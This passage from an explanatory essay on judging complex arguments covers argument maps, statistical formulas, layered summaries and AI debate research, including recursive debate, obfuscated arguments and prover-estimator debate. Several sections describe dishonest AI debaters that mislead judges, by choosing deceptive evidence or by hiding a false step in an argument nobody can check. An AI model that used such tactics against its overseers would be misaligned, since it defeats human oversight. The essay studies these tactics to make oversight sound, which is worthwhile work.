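Notes don't help much with relating clauses, but a list of cases does. Suppose surgery moves on the first weekend. That leaves four possible schedules for the other two departments:

| Maternity moves | Radiology moves | What rules the schedule out |
|---|---|---|
| First weekend | First weekend | All three clauses |
| First weekend | Second weekend | Page 31: surgery and maternity |
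| Second weekend | First weekend | Page 262: radiology and surgery |
| Second weekend | Second weekend | Page 148: maternity and radiology |

The other four schedules mirror these, and the judge can check each one against a single clause without considering all three together.

Such lists soon become too long. Ten departments and nine weekends allow about 3.5 billion schedules. The judge would instead need a single statement that covers all the clauses, or a computer program that searches the schedules, and either can omit an exception.

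An argument map is a diagram with lines connecting a conclusion to the evidence for and against it. The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore proposed charting trial evidence this way in 1913. A map of the scanner argument would show eight steps in a row, so the judge could see that the whole case fails if work can begin before the water main moves. A map of the ten hints could connect six of them to the hurried editor, making their overlap obvious.

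The disadvantage is that whoever draws the map chooses the connections. A line between two boxes can make a doubtful step look established, and it doesn't show how strong the support is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives some reason for caution. In its test, a small program built a graph linking each claim to the source sentences that supported or contradicted it, and the judge received the graph as text. The judge found 97.9% of the errors, but raised 5.5 times as many false alarms as it did with the full source. The program had done well on its own with answers of this kind, so the judge seems to have been unable to use the graph as the program did.

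A simpler map did help model judges. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, asked two models which of an expert's criteria a response violated. The researchers had arranged the criteria in a tree, under broader headings. Showing the judge the headings above each criterion raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. In a debate, this would mean labelling each excerpt with the part of the argument it belongs to.

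### Scores and a formula

The hard part with the ten hints is weighing them, so the judge can score each excerpt and leave the combining to a formula. Psychologists have compared formulas with expert judgment since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, Meehl reviewed twenty studies that predicted outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical methods consistently did better than skilled people.

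Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explains this by saying that people are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". The clearest example is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom eventually died. Expert doctors examined biopsies, coded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on the features they had coded did, so the doctors had noticed the relevant evidence but failed to combine it into a useful rating.

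The formula can be simple. Dawes compared ways of predicting how professors would later rate graduate students from the students' test scores, grades and the selectivity of their previous college. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the professors' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula with statistically fitted weights reached 0.38, and one that gave the three numbers equal weight reached 0.48. The committee's figure is rough because it covers only 23 of the 111 students.

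Later reviews differ on the size of formulas' advantage. William Grove and colleagues surveyed research in psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, and *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports a small but consistent average advantage of 0.12 standard deviations. The advantage may be greater in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found that people lost substantial accuracy when they combined the information themselves, even if they knew the job well. According to the abstract, reprinted by Decision Science News, formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%.

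A judge of the hospital plan could apply this method by giving each hint a likelihood ratio. It is best to do this one hint at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on halo effects, in which a rater's impression of one quality spreads to the others, as a reason to judge criteria separately. The judge then needs another column for redundancy. Suppose that six of the ten hints might come from the editor who revised the cost chapter in a hurry:

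| Hint | Ratio by itself | Possible shared cause | Ratio given the hints above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 99.7% of the grant | 1.3 | None | 1.3 |
| The reserve shrinks from 10% to 3% | 1.3 | None | 1.3 |
| Concrete is cheaper than the supplier's offer | 1.3 | None | 1.3 |
| The allowance for inflation is unusually low | 1.3 | None | 1.3 |
| The cost chapter is dated two days after the grant letter | 1.3 | Hurried editor | 1.3 |
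| Ward costs are in whole millions | 1.3 | Hurried editor | 1.05 |
| Two tables use prices from different years | 1.3 | Hurried editor | 1.05 |
| Furniture has no price | 1.3 | Hurried editor | 1.05 |
| An earlier cost table is missing | 1.3 | Hurried editor | 1.05 |
| One table leaves the architects' fees blank | 1.3 | Hurried editor | 1.05 |
| All ten multiplied | 13.8 | | 4.7 |

If one plan in ten has this flaw, the second column gives a probability of 0.60 and the last column 0.34. The judge would condemn the plan on the first figure and clear it on the second. If each of the five overlapping hints were worth 1.2 instead of 1.05, the 0.34 would rise to 0.51. So the formula does the arithmetic, but the verdict still depends on the judge's estimate of how much the hints overlap. The table shows this estimate, so the debaters can argue about a particular number. The numbers also hold only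 if nobody picked these ten hints because they looked suspicious.

The formula for combining scores may matter less than getting the scores right. Qian and colleagues kept a model's ratings fixed and combined them in four ways, with and without the tree of headings. Accuracy at picking the better of two responses ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge model and from 71.3% to 73.3% with the other. They compared the formulas only with one another, so the results don't show that a formula beats a judge's overall impression.

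Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* that judges who change the formula's result when it feels wrong tend to make predictions worse. They suggest scoring the judge's overall impression and adding that score to the formula, which generally does no harm unless the score gets a large weight. This could suit the experienced cost engineer who feels sure that the planners worked backwards but can't name a page that shows it. The engineer's impression would get one row in the table, though it probably overlaps with most of the other rows.

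Evidence for formulas comes mainly from repeated predictions whose outcomes researchers can eventually check, such as who will do well in a job. A debate about one hospital plan may never have such a check. Dawes recommends equal weights even when there is no outcome to measure, but only if each piece of evidence points in the same direction whatever the others show. The ten hints roughly meet this condition, but the moving clauses don't, so a judge who scored the clauses separately and multiplied the scores would miss the contradiction.

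Averaging scores would also fail for the scanner argument, because seven strong steps could make up for one that was false.

### Summaries of summaries

A 300-page plan that won't fit into a few pages of quotations can be summarised in layers. One model might condense each of thirty ten-page parts into a page, and another might condense those thirty pages into three for the judge. OpenAI researchers summarised whole books this way in 2021. Layering greatly reduces how much the judge has to hold in mind. The risk is that whoever writes the first layer has to decide what matters in each part without having seen the others.

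Suppose the ten hints are now independent, and each is in a different part of the hospital plan. In the appendix, the price of concrete is slightly below the supplier's offer. This is very weak evidence by itself, so the model that summarises the appendix can reasonably leave it out of a one-page summary. If the same happens to all ten hints, none of them reaches the judge. The judge stays at 10%, although the full evidence supports 60%, and every summary may be a fair account of its own ten pages.

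Even partial losses are serious. If each hint has a 50% chance of getting through each of the two layers, only two or three of the ten will usually reach the judge, who will end up at roughly 18%.

Joint contradictions disappear just as easily. The first layer might turn the clause on page 31 into "surgery and maternity will coordinate their use of the lift", and treat pages 148 and 262 similarly. The second layer might then condense these into a statement that the three departments will move over two weekends and have agreed how to share their facilities, which would not make a judge suspicious.

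Qian and colleagues measured a related loss when a judge worked down their tree of criteria. The judge first decided which broad headings might contain a violation, then checked only the criteria under those headings. If it wrongly ruled out a heading, it missed every violation under it. When a response had faults under several headings, the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified exactly the right set of violated criteria 16% of the time with the tree and 24% without it. The other judge's score fell by about two points. Both judges could see the full response throughout, so a judge that receives only summaries could do worse.

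Layered summaries work much better for claims about rates, because counts can be added without losing anything the claim depends on. Each part's summary only needs to include the number of estimates and how many are too low. Layered summaries can also preserve a chain of reasoning if each one includes the right date.

For weak hints, the summaries would need to list anything odd about the costs, however minor, with its page number. The people or models writing them can do this only if they know what to look for, which they can learn from the critic's accusation. A summary written after the accusation can therefore keep a concrete price that a general summary written beforehand would have left out.

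## Can a debate be arranged so that the judge checks only a few excerpts?

With all these aids, the judge still has to combine the excerpts. Debate was meant to avoid that. If one debater sets out every step from the excerpts to the conclusion, and the other says one step is false, the judge has to check only that step. In recursive debate, the debaters keep splitting the disputed step into smaller ones until they reach one the judge can check. The judge's capacity then limits how hard a single step can be, but not how many steps the argument can have.

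### Six pixels of a digit

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tried a version without words, using pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one named the right digit while the other named a wrong one. They took turns revealing single pixels, four or six in total, to the judge, a small neural network that saw nothing else of the picture. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. The programs couldn't fake a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

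With randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debates, the honest program won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though it had to beat all nine possible wrong digits to win a picture. The liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start. Without that rule, the honest program won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

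Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The programs could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest program couldn't show a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. A critic who can only quote the hospital plan has the same difficulty when the fault is an omission.

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 rerun in which the judge sees 4 of a picture's 36 squares, also compares it with a single adviser. When the judge had trained only on random squares, as in 2018, debate led to the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than the adviser did. But it was never more than 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four squares. When the judge trained on the evidence that each method produces, no form of debate was meaningfully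 better than the adviser. So a judge can do well with very little evidence if it is well chosen, but having an opponent may not be the reason.

These judges still had to combine all the pixels they saw. Irving and colleagues built another game that comes closer to recursive debate. Two people argue in words about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can assume she told the truth. The debaters can therefore describe hundreds of pixels while the judge looks at one. Lying was extremely difficult in informal play, but there are no formal results.

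### Why 13 bits can be enough

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the artifact and the transcript together, to always reach the right verdict. The debaters can write as much as they like.

Suppose a circuit can compute the answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one by a fixed rule, such as giving 1 only if both inputs are 1. The earliest gates take their inputs from the artifact, later gates take theirs from earlier ones, and the last gate gives the answer. The debate has three steps:

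1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads which gate Bob named, Alice's output for it and its two inputs, and checks the rule.

Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge reads three more:

debate query complexity ≤ log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit of 1,024 gates, that is 10 + 3 = 13 bits.

The judge needs to check only one gate. If every gate's output followed from its inputs, and the inputs taken from the artifact were genuine, the last gate would be right. So if Alice's answer is wrong, at least one gate breaks its rule, and Bob can name it. If she has computed everything correctly, any gate Bob names will pass.

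The judge can't do much better than this. If the answer depends on all n bits of the artifact, the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits in total from the artifact and the transcript, or 10 bits when n is 1,024. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different bits across all possible debates. If that number is less than n, the judge will never read some bit of the artifact, even when the answer depends on it. Letting the judge choose bits at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers the minimum by at most three bits.

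Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove, more generally, that debate can settle a question with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to log n exactly when the question belongs to the class PSPACE/poly. These are the questions a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of n and a hint of similarly limited length that depends only on n. Irving and colleagues had shown that debate can settle a very similar class if the judge reads the whole transcript. The newer proof makes that judge's reasoning part of the debate. Alice writes out how someone who had read the whole transcript would reach a verdict, and Bob names one wrong step.

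Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs only around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. The bound they prove grows with the size of the circuit, from 23 bits for a million gates to 43 for a trillion, but even 43 bits is tiny. A more important limitation is that the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. Whether debates between real language models behave this way is still unknown.

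### The hospital plan, one step at a time

Recursive debate can reduce what the judge reads from 45 clauses to one in the moving-weekends example, where ten departments had nine weekends between them. The critic claims that no schedule works, the defender has to propose one, and the critic quotes a clause that the proposed schedule breaks. Such a clause always exists because at least two departments must share a weekend in any schedule. If the clause has an exception, the defender can quote it in reply. The judge still has to assume that the defender would have found a working schedule if there were one.

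Debate also makes it manageable to check the claim that most of the plan's estimates are too low. Irving and colleagues describe a debate about the number of primes below some huge number. Alice gives a count for the whole range and for each half, Bob says which half's count is wrong, and they keep halving until one number is left for the judge to test.

In the same way, the critic can label each of the 400 estimates and add up the labels in a tree of subtotals. Say the critic counts 240 low estimates, 131 in the first half of the list and 109 in the second. The defender agrees with 131 but counts only 59 in the second half. The critic must then split the 109 into 57 and 52, and the defender picks one of those to dispute. After at most nine splits they reach a single estimate, and the judge decides whether it is too low. If the critic's subtotals don't add up, the defender can point to the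 wrong sum, and the judge only has to add two numbers. The critic might leave sound estimates off the list, but the defender can expose this by quoting one that is missing.

The ten hints are harder. The critic can write the argument out as prior odds of 1 to 9, ten likelihood ratios of 1.3, and a multiplication that gives a probability of 0.60. The defender will accept the multiplication but dispute that a certain hint has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, or that the hints are independent.

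The judge cannot tell from any excerpt of the plan whether a hint is worth 1.3. The debaters could argue about how often honest planners finish a cost chapter two days after the grant letter, but the judge would need to see other hospital plans to check their claims. The errors can also be too small to identify. If each of the ten hints is really worth 1.2, the verdict should be 0.41 instead of 0.60, but the judge could hardly call any single figure wrong.

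Independence is a claim about all ten hints at once, so the judge may have to consider all ten together to check it. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on debates between people, suggests a partial remedy in which each answer is conditional on the ones before it, as in the table that scored each hint given the hints above it. The defender could then dispute a single figure, such as the one for the missing cost table, by citing only two or three excerpts. But if the hints overlap in some vaguer way, the last figure still depends on all nine earlier hints.

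Barnes and Christiano also faced debaters whose claims were each correct but misleading together. They let the opponent dispute which answer the claims support overall. Unfortunately, which answer the ten hints support overall is the question the judge began with.

### Getting to a step the judge can check

People find it hard to pin an opponent down to one step. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they held in 2019 on physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or changed the subject. These debates didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

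The researchers therefore introduced strict rules. Each debater makes an argument of two to four claims and objects to parts of the other's argument. The next round is about one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

Another problem is that a debater with only 250 characters can easily be vague and later claim to have meant something else. The researchers responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of what was said after that point, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. This is awkward to arrange with people but easy with language models.

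### Mistakes that neither debater can find

Better rules don't help if the honest debater doesn't know which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither can find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factors besides 1 and itself, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can run a test which proves that the number has other factors, so one of those two claims must be false. But anyone who could reliably identify the false claim could also factor the number, which Barnes and Christiano take to be infeasible. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest debater's proof must have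 a mistake somewhere.

The same method works on other subjects. To defend a false claim, the debater picks a statement with about a 50% chance of being true, and argues both that it is true and that it implies the claim. Exactly one of these is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then supports each in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and one is false. With 1,024 gates, the judge needed only 13 bits because Bob knew which gate to name. If Bob has to guess, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming the false statement.

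A judge can't easily tell such an argument from an honest one. The honest arguments about physics were also long, and the debaters wrote around 30 statements before they were halfway through. The largest disagreement about a final statement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a mistake, or robust enough to be right unless it has many mistakes.

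In the hospital debate, the defender could split the claim that the planners built up the costs honestly into a thousand statements about quantities, wages and prices. The experienced cost engineer may be sure that the budget came first but, like the debaters Barnes described, unable to point to a false one. Debate can be used to check step-by-step reasoning, but it probably works much worse for knowledge that comes from recognising patterns.

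### Putting a probability on each step

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the debater who makes an argument must also find the mistake in the other debater's estimates. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until a person judges the last one. Alice earns points for getting the direction of Bob's error right, and more if the error is large.

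Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, he is off by only about one point, so she no longer benefits from hiding a mistake where nobody can find it.

The method has conditions. Alice must know the answer to every subclaim she uses, and each step can have only a few subclaims, because Bob's work grows exponentially with their number. Her argument must also be stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't make a large difference to the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. (A version from July 2026 corrects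 this definition, after a mistake in the earlier one had undermined the main theorem.)

If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses. An honest Bob can still beat false claims, so a lack of stable arguments makes the method less useful but not less safe. The guarantee also holds only on average. Training rewards Alice for being right on nearly all questions, but the right side is not guaranteed to win every debate.

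The measure ρ helps compare the claims about the hospital plan. If the critic labels 240 estimates as too low, the claim "most estimates are too low" is false only if at least 40 of those labels are false. Each label could then have a one in six chance of being false while the claim is certain to be false, so ρ is 6.

| Claim | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most estimates are too low, because 240 of 400 are | 40 false labels | 6 |
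| Most estimates are too low, because 201 of 400 are | 1 false label | 201 |
| The scanners will arrive too late | 1 false step out of 8 | 8 |
| The ten hints make the flaw more likely than not | 2 worthless hints out of 10, or a large overlap | 5 |

By this measure, the ten hints make a more robust argument than the scanner chain. But the judge and the debaters may all be unable to tell how strongly a hint supports the conclusion.

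Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, base a simpler rule on the same measure. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with suitable weights, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If Alice's claim is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. This guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

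For the list with 240 labels, 17 random checks would expose a false claim about 95% of the time, but for the list with 201, someone would have to check nearly every label. Arguments with several levels need many more attempts, because the chance of reaching a false statement after d levels can be as low as 1/ρᵈ, which is 1 in 216 when ρ is 6 and there are three levels. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if it can only request human judgments and has no information about how people make them.

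Each debate still ends with one check, which may be enough for training a model over a huge number of debates. A judge with one hospital plan and one afternoon can't hold hundreds of debates, so the defender would have to predict the judge's answers, search privately for the false statement, and show the judge only that statement.

Repeated checks also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a judge who makes errors and rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. Under this rule, adding checks makes both true and false claims less likely to pass. If the judge is right about each estimate 95% of the time, an accurate list passes 17 checks only 42% of the time. Several small checks can still be better than one large one, but only if they are easier by enough to offset the added chances of error.

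### When a few checks made judges worse

In a small experiment in 2026, judges did worse when they could check a few facts than when they could check none. The debates were about three invented worlds, each with a description about a page long, and the 106 questions required several facts from a description. Both debaters were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and had the description in front of them. The judge saw only the debate, but could ask another model whether the description supported a particular statement. This is how often the dishonest debater won:

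| Checks allowed | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | Llama 3 8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, compared with 318 for each of the others.

The experimenter read the debates in which checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found two explanations. In about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, the judge checked a roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the other model rejected it over a detail. In one case, the judge asked whether someone had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description showed that they had paid but not whether there was a dispute, and the model answered "no". In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted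 the whole argument.

These are old, fairly weak models, and a better fact-checker would have prevented some of the errors. The judges also chose what to check, whereas in recursive debate the opponent chooses a step that the conclusion depends on. A judge of the hospital plan might choose to check the water main's date, confirm that it will move on 31 May at the earliest, and side with the critic. But the defender never disputed that date, only whether work on the north side has to wait for the move.
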